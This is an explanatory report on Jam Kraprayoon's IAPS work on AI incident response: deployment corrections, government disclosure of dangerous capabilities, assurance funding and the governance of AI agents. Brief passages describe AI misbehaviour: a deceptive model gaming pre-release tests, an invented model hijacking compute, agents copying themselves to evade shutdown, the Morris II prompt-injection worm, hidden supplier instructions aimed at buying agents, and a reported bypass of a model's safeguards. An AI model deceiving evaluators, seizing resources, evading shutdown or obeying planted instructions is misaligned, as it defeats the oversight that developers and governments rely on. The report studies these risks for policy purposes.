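# Jam Kraprayoon on AI incident response and oversight mechanisms for frontier AI

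## Kraprayoon's career and the 2023 framework for correcting deployed models

Jam Kraprayoon is a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies the risks of advanced AI and advises policymakers, mainly in the United States. He works on how governments and companies can find out in time that an AI system has become dangerous, and how they can respond. He has written almost all of this work with others. It focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It draws heavily on incident response, the cybersecurity practice of planning in advance how to detect a harmful event, contain it and recover from it.

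### From public administration to AI policy

Kraprayoon holds a BSc in Government from the London School of Economics and an MPhil in Politics from Oxford. According to his profile at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US science policy organization where he was later a fellow, he worked early in his career on public sector reform, regulation and strategic foresight as a program officer at the Asian Productivity Organization, an intergovernmental body. He then became a manager at the Effective Institutions Project, a group that looks for ways to improve important institutions.

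In September 2022, Kraprayoon joined Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to the effective altruism movement, as a research fellow on its General Longtermism team, a job missing from his profiles at FAS, IAPS and Lawfare. The team looked for new projects that might reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Joe O'Brien, later one of his co-authors, started there as a fellow the same month.

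His main project that year was on air sterilization, not AI. According to Rethink Priorities, he studied whether its mass deployment, particularly using germicidal ultraviolet light, could slow the spread of airborne disease, and found the case reasonably convincing. He worked on a report for funders with the advocacy group 1Day Sooner and ran surveys on what Americans thought of the technology. Those surveys explain the comments about ultraviolet terminology on his EA Forum page.

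Kraprayoon turned to AI in 2023. His team, by then renamed the Existential Security team, had made him a research analyst, and in June Rethink Priorities (2023) announced that he and three colleagues would work only on launching new organizations concerned with AI. He wrote about half the project descriptions in Rethink Priorities' *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk*, a list of twenty ideas. Two of them, a database of AI incidents and a crisis planning and response unit, are closely related to his later work, though the post doesn't list who wrote each entry. In forum comments, Kraprayoon called the US probably the most important national actor for AI risk, and thought international governance would be much harder to achieve because it would have to involve China. He has also argued that Southeast Asian states gain influence over AI governance by bargaining together.

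IAPS grew out of Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy team in 2023. Its launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, gave its mission as reducing risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI. Rethink Priorities is still its fiscal sponsor, so it runs the institute's operations, and IAPS answers to its board. The institute takes no money from for-profit organizations, which matters because its recommendations often apply to AI companies. Kraprayoon first worked there on the reporting of new AI capabilities. He is now on its Frontier Security team, where he works on AI agents and cyberattacks.

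### Why a released model may need correcting

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an IAPS paper published on September 30, 2023, asked what a developer should do when a model already in public use turns out to be dangerous. Kraprayoon isn't an author, though the paper is easy to credit to him by mistake. He is one of forty people thanked for feedback in the acknowledgements, and he later wrote with O'Brien and Shaun Ee. His 2024 proposal on disclosing dangerous capabilities cites the paper.

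The paper starts with the limits of testing before release. Tools for measuring dangerous capabilities were at an early stage in 2023, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than anyone can test. Some dangers appear only after release, when the model interacts with other software, other models and people trying to misuse it, and other harms take time to build up. A deceptive model might also recognize a test and behave well until it was over.

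A model's capabilities also change after release. Researchers improve its performance by connecting it to outside tools, automating prompt writing, or wrapping it in software that lets it plan and act in a loop. Developers release small updates, sometimes without new testing. These gains can arrive much faster than a new base model, which takes months to develop.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that makes a seemingly harmless change, raising the number of prompts customers may send per hour. The model is unaltered, but agent software that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run without a break. Journalists soon discover that opposition forces are using the software to destabilize a small country's government. The company then restores the hourly cap for everyone except customers it had cleared in advance, such as emergency services.

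### The corrections and the four stages

A deployment correction is a developer's restriction or withdrawal of a model already in use, made because a danger has come to light. The framework has five types, running roughly from mild to severe:

- Restrictions on users: the developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps access open only for an approved list (an allowlist).
- Limits on frequency: it caps the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of users, or of applications built on the model.
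- Restrictions on capabilities or features: it filters outputs, shortens the text that the model can take into account at once, stops customers from training the model further, or limits how far the model can act on its own.
- Restrictions on use: it bans high-stakes applications, cuts off web browsing and other tools, or offers only narrower versions.
- Shutdown: it takes the model off the market, powers down the servers, destroys the model, or bars its return until an independent review approves.

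Developers can combine these, for example by letting outside auditors keep a feature that everyone else loses. Partial restrictions are useful because a company that can only shut a model down completely will be slow to do so. All of these options depend on the developer controlling access, as it does when customers reach a model over the internet. Once a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) are public or stolen, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that their framework is then of little use.

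The corrections are part of a four-stage process adapted from US government guidance on computer security incidents. The process depends mostly on preparation. The company lists the threats it fears, sets a threshold for each, and decides who may act when a threshold is crossed. For biological weapons, the threshold might be clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would then hold an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical customers back to the previous generation of the model until it had fixed the problem. Safety-critical customers also have to prepare. They need contracts that allow for sudden restrictions, and an older model, ordinary software or human staff to fall back on.

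Monitoring then means repeatedly testing the model's capabilities, automatically scanning its inputs and outputs, and following outside reports, including the news. Someone also has to sort the alarms. Staff learn to ignore them if the thresholds are too low, but the company can miss a catastrophe if the thresholds are too high.

In the execution stage, the company alerts government and industry partners, assesses the severity of the incident, and treats containment and repair as separate tasks. Closing a user's account may stop a pathogen design from spreading if it hasn't left that account. If the user has already shared the design, containment has failed, and wider restrictions can only prevent a repeat. Repair means changing the model so that it no longer produces such designs, then testing that the change worked and broke nothing else. Recovery and follow-up cover notifying customers,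 reviewing why earlier checks missed the problem, and deciding whether to restore service, for which the paper sets a very high bar.

Another of the invented cases shows why the framework puts so much emphasis on who may decide. In the middle of the night, a model starts hijacking requests meant for other copies of itself to gain computing power. When customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off all but essential users, yet the strange answers continue. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the security team consults the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

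It's a good illustration, but its assumptions determine the outcome, since the company had written the playbook, set the 3% rule and listed its essential users before anything went wrong. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly borrow their plan from fields where such plans are routine, but they offer no evidence about how it performs at an AI company.

### Why companies hesitate

Withdrawing a model breaks the products that customers have built on it. Some customers will leave for a competitor, and others may have a legal claim if their contracts didn't mention that the model could be withdrawn. These losses grow as more customers use the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before much depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once hospitals,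 power companies and thousands of smaller applications depend on it.

Competition makes this worse. A cautious firm that withdraws its model loses business immediately, while a less cautious rival keeps selling something similar. If openly available models are about to reach the same level, withdrawal may not delay the danger by much anyway. The paper also acknowledges that its own proposal could lead firms in a hurry to play down dangers before release and rely on later corrections to fix whatever they missed.

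Their remedies include clearer contracts, service credits for customers, penalties for firms that fail to pull a dangerous model, and a mutual fund, modeled on shipowners' insurance clubs, to cover part of a firm's losses when it has to pull one. They call these ideas tentative. Contracts and credits make a withdrawal cheaper, but they do nothing about rivals that stay on the market. Addressing that problem takes either an agreement among competitors or government action.

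### A voluntary withdrawal and a compelled one

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed what they told it, even bad ideas. Users complained within days. OpenAI first adjusted the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version. It later said that its tests before launch had looked good, that some testers had felt something was off, and that none of its launch checks had specifically measured flattery.

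Much of this fits the framework. Testing missed a fault in a small update, users raised the alarm, and OpenAI tried a mild correction before a stronger one. But the episode offers little evidence about whether a company would hesitate to withdraw a model, because OpenAI had a working predecessor ready, customers lost almost nothing by going back to it, and the fault itself was embarrassing. The decision would be harder if a model's dangerous ability were also what customers pay for.

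Anthropic faced something closer to that case in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), recounts that on June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the US. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

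The two sides disagree about what went wrong. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, in a way that made a cyber weapon workable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic described a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. If Sacks is right, Anthropic showed the reluctance that O'Brien and colleagues predicted, but by its own account it declined to withdraw a product over a trivial finding. There isn't enough public information to tell which account is correct, and the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared.

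Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely relied on export control rules, which let it require a license immediately by sending a letter. Nobody had enforced those rules against access to an AI model before, and it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export.

Whoever was right about the danger, the episode supports the framework's emphasis on preparation. The government had asked for a restriction on users, the mildest type on the list, but it became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners. This was in effect an allowlist, created two weeks late; O'Brien and colleagues would have had one ready beforehand. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, after 18 days offline by Rasser's count in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI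 Down* (2026). CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt the cyber defenders who had been using the models. The ban on foreign employees could also have stopped some of the researchers needed for the repair from working on it.

The framework is less useful for the dispute itself, because it assumes that the developer will recognize the danger, act on it, and alert the government as a partner. O'Brien and colleagues leave it to later research to determine who should settle disagreements over what counts as a dangerous capability. Government compulsion also did not remove the competitive problem. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities, so Anthropic alone bore the disadvantage.

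Rasser complains that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating such a finding and no proportionate remedies once someone has made it. Ten days before the letter, an executive order had created a voluntary mechanism for companies and government to work together on releasing frontier models. Kraprayoon and his co-authors had addressed how a report of a dangerous capability should reach the government, and who should then judge it, in their 2024 proposal.

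## Reporting dangerous capabilities to government: the 2024 proposal

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposed that one US government office receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to whoever could act on them. IAPS published the paper in June 2024, and Kraprayoon is the third of its six authors. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a short memo that FAS published the same month, proposed the core of the plan to Congress.

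A dual-use capability is an AI ability that could seriously harm security or public safety and may also help defenders. For example, a model that finds unknown flaws in a power grid's software could help an attacker exploit them or an operator fix them first. Both works take their definition from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

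### Four gaps

O'Brien and colleagues drew up a first list of problems and fixes from existing documents, then tried it out on 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, testing organizations and universities. They revised the design as they went, and the final version differs substantially from the first. This is a sensible way to learn what officials and companies would object to, but it can't show that the system would work. They ended up with four gaps:

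- Evaluation: tests for dangerous capabilities miss things, a test built for one company's model may not work on another's, and nobody has agreed on how much capability is dangerous.
- Reporting: people who find a dangerous capability have reasons to keep quiet, and no obvious office to tell.
- Coordination: companies had to send some test results to the Commerce Department under the 2023 order, but the office that received them had neither the mandate nor the staff to sort and circulate them.
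- Defense: no agency clearly owns some of the newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act autonomously.

O'Brien and colleagues assume that testing will improve and don't try to solve the first gap themselves. This is a large assumption, because a reporting system can only pass on what someone has detected.

### From finder to defender

The proposal loosely adapts a cybersecurity practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program privately tells the maker, or a go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The maker then has time to release a fix before anyone publishes the details.

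AI capabilities fit this pattern only partly. The software's maker can usually fix a flaw with a patch. But models from several companies may share a capability, the companies may want to keep it, and the fix often has to be made outside the models, in the grid's software or in how DNA suppliers screen orders. The warning therefore has to reach many more people than one software maker.

O'Brien and colleagues give the participants three roles. Finders discover dangerous capabilities, and may be a developer's own staff, hired testers, government evaluators or independent researchers. The coordinator receives their reports, sorts them and sends the important ones to defenders, who act on them. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies, cloud computing providers and firms in the threatened industry.

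In the paper's main example, a leading company tests a model partway through training and finds that it has suddenly become much better at discovering and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company reports this to the coordinator, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead agency for cyber threats. CISA checks the result with its own tests, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and limits its deployment. Over the following months, federal agencies and the company use the model to find flaws across many sectors so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similarly capable model, and its attacks on American infrastructure achieve very little.

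In a second example, a biological design tool gets better at producing viable pathogens, and agencies respond by tracking it, restricting access and helping DNA suppliers improve their screening.

The cyber story ends well because the defenders get a full year's lead and patch most of the serious flaws in that time, neither of which is guaranteed. Something like the patching stage happened in 2026, though without a government coordinator. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts how Anthropic held back a Mythos model that spring because of its cyber abilities and set up Project Glasswing to give defenders controlled access first.

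### Why a private warning buys time

Early warning only helps if defenders can use the time before an attack. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this requires either that hostile actors don't know the capability exists, or that they know but can't get a model that has it. If the model itself might escape control, the developer's security must also be good enough to contain it.

Knowledge can spread through a leak, espionage, or a user's social media post about a released model. Once a model's weights are public or stolen, no developer can take back access, and the 2023 framework also stopped being useful at that point. A developer might also give an untrustworthy employee too much access to an internal model.

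Even perfect secrecy and security wouldn't preserve the lead forever, because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper and rival developers eventually catch up. In the biological example, forecasts suggest that a much broader set of actors could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. A coordinator that took three months to sort that report could use up half of that time. The proposal therefore favors reports made before release, ideally during training.

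Several interviewees worried that a capability could grow a little with each update and never trigger an alarm. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest starting with a small office that works like a fire alarm, then moving to continuous monitoring if evidence of serious danger builds up. They thought in 2024 that the models of the day posed no immediate concern of this kind.

### Who should receive the reports

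The most important recommendation is that Congress create the coordinator and require developers of the most advanced models to report their test results. The memo proposes applying this duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold expected to cover only a few large companies. Officials could adjust the threshold as technology changed. The paper adds that the law should set deadlines, and cites as precedents rules that give federal agencies one hour to report a computer security incident and infrastructure companies 72 hours.

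Congress or the president would also appoint a lead agency for each type of threat, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons. The coordinator would remain responsible for risks that no lead agency covered, including models acting autonomously. Threats to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council. The US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main AI testing body, would get money to expand government testing, so that the government wouldn't depend entirely on what companies told it. Companies would open a reporting channel for outside researchers and prepare response plans that include the deployment corrections from the 2023 framework.

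The paper names four possible homes for the coordinator and finds none of them obvious:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, already received companies' reports and understood AI hardware.
- The AI Safety Institute had the most relevant expertise. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which isn't a regulator, so companies might have been more open with it.
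- CISA had experience in sharing information about cyber threats with companies and across government.
- The Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies had links to classified testing facilities and nuclear specialists, though the memo points out that it was much smaller than the others.

In the memo, Kraprayoon and colleagues chose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to receive the reports, mainly because it already received them and knew the companies that supply computing power. That gave Congress a specific proposal to vote on. But they also complain that BIS shared little with the rest of government, and companies may be reluctant to confide in BIS because it is a regulator. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic suspend two models also came from the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, probably under export control rules. A non-regulator such as the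 AI Safety Institute looks like the better choice for getting companies to be candid, although NIST, which housed the institute, was short of money in 2024.

### Objections and replies

Many of the interviewees independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company that can't tell which capabilities count as dangerous may report everything to avoid liability, or hold back a report in case the legal protections don't cover it. O'Brien and colleagues want NIST to lead work on a common standard. Their model is CISA's system for software flaws, which assigns each flaw a response, from "track" to "act," based on features such as the likely public harm. With such a system, officials would at least know what to do with a report. O'Brien and colleagues concede that "high" danger might mean 10 expected deaths to one person and 1,000 to another, and improving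 the reporting forms can't resolve that difference unless the tests improve too.

A large number of poor reports could also make it hard to find the few that matter. O'Brien and colleagues expect most reports to come from 5 to 10 companies that test their models roughly every quarter. They budget $8 million a year and 15 staff for 100 to 1,000 reports, or about 7 to 67 per person. Trusted reporters would get an electronic signature that moved their reports up the queue. The number of reports from companies looks manageable, but the number from the general public is harder to predict, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that many of those may have low credibility.

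Some of the legal risks fall on people who are trying to help. A tester who gets a model to infer nuclear secrets might break the Espionage Act or the Atomic Energy Act. Proving that a model can design an illegal drug might require making the drug. Companies also fear losing trade secrets, and employees may have signed agreements not to talk. The proposed remedies include protection for whistleblowers, exemptions from public records requests, and contracts that limit what agencies may do with a report. Most of these need action by Congress or federal lawyers. Hersman warned in 2026 that passing on controlled findings could still expose a company to civil and criminal penalties, which makes it safer for companies not to report them.

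Collecting so much sensitive knowledge in one place is also dangerous. The plan would limit this danger by leaving out of the reports the details a competitor would most want (a model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques). Strict rules would govern how the office stored and shared the rest. These measures protect trade secrets better than they protect the public, because the reports would still describe which models had which dangerous abilities, what safeguards the company planned, and where the computers were. A spy who stole the files would learn the information the system is meant to keep secret, so the coordinator's security would have to be excellent from the first day.

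### What became of the idea

Kraprayoon and colleagues warned in the memo that the next administration might overturn the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110, and they suggested voluntary reports and information-sharing contracts as a fallback. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the mandatory reports to BIS. Federal policy has since relied mostly on voluntary arrangements.

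Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, provided a partial replacement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, the order directed the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director. It also asked developers to give the government 30 days to examine powerful new models before other trusted partners received them. The arrangement resembles the coordinator proposed in 2024, but it is voluntary and focuses on cyber threats. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers could decline to take part, that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse, and that pooling sensitive data in federal systems could attract attackers.

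California, New York and the EU have gone further than the US federal government in requiring reports, mostly of incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit from January 2027. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission.

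These laws serve a different purpose from the 2024 proposal, in which Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted reports on capabilities so that defenders could act before an incident occurred. California comes closest, because it also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. However, a state emergency office lacks the access to intelligence and the national authority of the agencies Kraprayoon and colleagues had in mind.

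In July 2026, Hersman, a former US defense official now at the research group GovAI, proposed a more secretive body called an AI threat fusion center, where government and company staff with security clearances would share classified information. Under the 2024 plan, information mainly goes from companies to agencies. Hersman's center would also tell companies how hostile groups are trying to obtain and use weapons, so that developers could design better tests and safeguards. She would start with biological risks and bar the government from using what companies share to punish them. That protection looks especially important after the Commerce order, which she thinks left trust between companies and the government low.

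### The cryptography disclosures

In late 2026 AI companies privately reported a dangerous discovery to the US government, much as Kraprayoon and his co-authors had imagined in their 2024 paper. The comparison is this report's, not theirs, and the companies' statement doesn't mention the paper.

While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to the companies' joint statement of December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The companies promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office had announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The NSA urged operators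 of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Company staff made these discoveries and reported them before releasing the models, without the reporting law that the 2024 paper proposed. This is some evidence that companies will come forward voluntarily. But a company risks much less by telling the government about a flaw in everybody's encryption than by reporting a danger that might keep its own product off the market. It's also impossible to say how much time the warning gave, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

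This case was always going to be hard to keep private. In the paper's cyber example, officials can work through the agencies responsible for each sector, but here the defenders include a large share of the people who run secure websites and networks, too many to warn in confidence. On the day of the NSA's advisory, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from it that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used type of encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought (Valsorda 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). Whether or not he is right, a hostile reader could have made the same guess. Restricting the models may also protect less than usual, since someone who works out the mathematics probably won't need the model to use it.

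The joint statement doesn't name the office that received the reports, and the public messages came from several agencies. NIST (2026), which sets civilian encryption standards, stated on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and still trusted its post-quantum standards. This was useful reassurance about the replacement, but it didn't identify the older methods at risk. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticizes the government for withholding that information and argues that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA. His argument has merit under the 2024 proposal's own standard, which calls for an impartial coordinator. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it has a reason to want some weaknesses kept secret.

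The companies' openness may also have led to limits on their research. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI cryptography work, and that the NSA may require security clearances and a first look at future findings. The companies didn't mention a pause in their joint statement. In 2024 Kraprayoon and colleagues had assured Congress that their plan placed no restrictions on how companies conduct their activities. If reporting a discovery can lead the government to halt the research behind it, companies have a reason to delay reporting.

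## Governing AI agents: the 2025 field guide and the case for independent testing

The 2024 disclosure plan depended on others developing better tests for dangerous capabilities. Kraprayoon took up this problem in two papers on AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems to show that they meet stated requirements.

### Two proposals for AI assurance

In July 2024, a week after Britain's change of government, Kraprayoon and Bill Anderson-Samways, a colleague at IAPS, used *Assuring growth* (2024) to ask ministers to build up an assurance industry. The paper's case is mostly economic: hospitals and businesses will hold back from AI they can't trust, and British firms could earn money by supplying the tools that make it trustworthy.

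They wanted a three-year roadmap toward mandatory standards for risk assessment, safety and security, at least where the risks are significant. The government would also spend £10 million on grants for early-stage tools, and £50 million on prizes and other payments that a firm collects only after solving a set problem. One suggested prize would go to a method that lets outside auditors confirm facts about a model, such as whether its training data contained sensitive information, without exposing the data.

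The standards matter most here. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways complain that President Biden's 2023 order mainly required companies to report, and compare this to a climate policy that only makes firms report their emissions. A government can learn from reports what companies have found, but companies also need a reason to search thoroughly.

The market forecast is less convincing. The investment firm Juniper Ventures predicts that assurance technology will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, so sales would have to more than double every year. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways estimate that British firms could earn £18 billion of this a year. A few months later, *Assuring a responsible future for AI*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), valued the country's mature cybersecurity assurance industry at nearly £4 billion. The argument for standards doesn't depend on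 the forecast.

Kraprayoon (2025) made a related case to the US government in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo he wrote alone as a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists. He asks for research money and doesn't propose mandatory standards. Under his proposal, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would name priorities, and the NSF and the defense research agency DARPA would lead a consortium in which companies contribute access to their models. A fellowship for young researchers would cost about $40 million a year, including the small grants the fellows would hand out.

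Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that drive customers away, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. He thinks they will neglect basic research into how models acquire unexpected abilities, defenses against hostile states, and failures that arise when several companies' agents interact, where it's unclear who is liable. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the following month, included sections on robustness research, AI evaluations and federal incident response, though there is no evidence that the memo influenced it.

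Outside testing is a form of oversight because a regulator can't judge a model on its developer's word alone. The developer wants to sell the product, and the regulator often lacks the skills or access to check it. The DRCF, British regulators' joint forum on digital regulation, made a similar point in its post *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). It said regulators can hold firms accountable for their AI systems, and that it sees the new market of outside testers as an important element of assurance. But neither of Kraprayoon's papers deals with who should choose and pay the tester, which matters because an auditor who depends on the developer for fees, or on its goodwill for access, isn't very independent.

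### Agents and their risks

The US memo lists the measurement and security of AI agents among its priorities. Kraprayoon had covered agents at length two months earlier in *AI Agent Governance*, an IAPS field guide he wrote with Williams and Fayyaz.

The 2025 field guide defines an AI agent as a system that can achieve goals in the world on its own, with little or no instruction about how to do so. A system is more of an agent if it can pursue vaguer and longer-term goals, act without going through a person, and adapt to surprises.

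Most of today's agents consist of a language model and software, called scaffolding, that gives the model a memory and connects it to tools such as a web browser. The model chooses a step, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Errors build up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, so it has to notice its errors and recover from them.

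The guide opens with two imagined futures. In the first, agents keep elderly people company, help them manage appointments, and speed up medical research. Only agents with a verified identity may trade on financial platforms, and automatic logs let people see what agents have done. In the second, agents that no one oversees anymore keep thousands of shell companies running and buy up abandoned shopping malls, which drives up property prices. Other agents attack hospitals, and the police can't shut them down even after discovering the crime.

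Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz don't present either future as likely. AI agents are powerful in both, and the futures differ mostly in whether people prepared. The contrast makes the guide's thesis clear, but two stories can't show that preparation would work.

The guide sorts the risks into four groups:

- Malicious use: a chatbot can explain how to commit a crime, while an agent may be able to carry out every step for someone who lacks the skill.
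- Accidents and loss of control: some failures are mundane, as when Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a refund policy and a tribunal made the airline pay. At the other extreme, organizations might hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, or agents might copy themselves and evade shutdown.
- Security: tools, memory and contact with other agents all give attackers a way in. Researchers built a worm, Morris II, that spreads between AI email assistants by hiding an instruction to pass itself on.
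- Wider social effects: agents could displace workers and concentrate power. They could also move millions of customers from one company to another at once, with effects similar to a bank run.

### Five kinds of intervention

The guide classifies safeguards by their intended outcome. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. This example isn't from the guide, but most of the measures are.

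Alignment means getting the agent to pursue what the manufacturer actually wants, and giving the manufacturer good reason to believe it does. An agent told only to cut spending might buy parts that soon break, or split a large order to stay below the amount that needs approval. The developer can train the agent to match the manufacturer's attitude to risk, then test it on simulated purchases. The developer has to test the whole agent because models trained to refuse harmful requests in a chat often comply when they run as agents, according to evidence cited in the guide.

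Even well-aligned agents can cause harm when they interact. In one set of simulations cited in the guide, two self-driving cars had both learned to drive safely, one by American and one by Indian conventions for yielding. They crashed 77.5% of the time. Two buying agents could similarly bid up the price of a scarce part without either malfunctioning.

Control covers external limits on the agent that should hold even if alignment fails. The manufacturer can cap the size of orders, allow only approved suppliers, and require a person to sign off on anything expensive. It also needs a way to interrupt the agent, preferably without leaving an order half-finished. The manufacturer could undo some mistakes afterward, much as banks void fraudulent payments, but only if the bank or supplier cooperates.

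Visibility lets people see what the agent is doing. The manufacturer keeps logs of the agent's quotes, messages and orders, and suppliers can use an agent identifier to check which agent they are dealing with and whom it represents. Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz acknowledge that visibility can conflict with privacy and security. A full record of the manufacturer's negotiations, for example, would be useful to a competitor.

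Security and robustness measures protect the agent from attackers and unfamiliar situations. A dishonest supplier could hide instructions on its website for the agent to order from it. The manufacturer can test the agent against such tricks, keep it in an isolated environment, and let only authorized staff give it instructions.

Societal integration covers laws and institutions. If the agent orders 10,000 faulty valves, someone has to decide whether the manufacturer, the developer or the supplier pays. In the guide's own hypothetical case, an advertising agent places a client's ads beside extremist content, and the developer pays most because it hadn't tested the agent adequately. Societal integration also includes schemes to broaden access to agents, so that the benefits don't go only to people who can afford them.

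Sorting the measures by outcome makes gaps easy to spot, such as when a company has excellent logs but no way to stop its agent. The manufacturer still can't tell from this how much oversight this agent needs.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, published the same month, come closer to answering that question. They grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are), goal complexity and generality. Their examples include AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's self-driving car:

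| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo is superb at Go but can affect only the game, so it needs little oversight. A highly autonomous system may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. The grades can also change even if the model doesn't. The manufacturer's agent becomes much riskier once it can pay for the parts it recommends, and the company should then review it again.

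The efficacy scale has a gap, though. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments where the agent acts through people, and physical ones. Many commercial agents don't fit any of these exactly. For example, an agent that pays invoices online takes real, direct actions, but not on physical objects. The scale is still a useful complement to the guide, since the scale helps decide how strict to be and the guide helps decide which kinds of measure to consider.

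### How far agents have come

The guide's evidence on what agents can do is now out of date. Its table of results from December 2024 includes tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. In those tests, agents matched people on software and research tasks that took a person about 30 minutes, but finished fewer than 20% of those that took an hour or more. On WebArena, a test of using websites, the best agent succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

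Progress since then has been very fast. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median forecast in January 2026 was that the best model would manage 24-hour software tasks about half the time by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which covers METR's latest update, reports that by November agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or forty hours. The guide cited research that found task length doubling every seven months. At that rate, task length would have grown from half an hour in December 2024 to only about five hours by November 2026. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks.

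The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It measures how many real freelance projects agents complete to a professional standard. The best agent completed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8% in 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the newer model.

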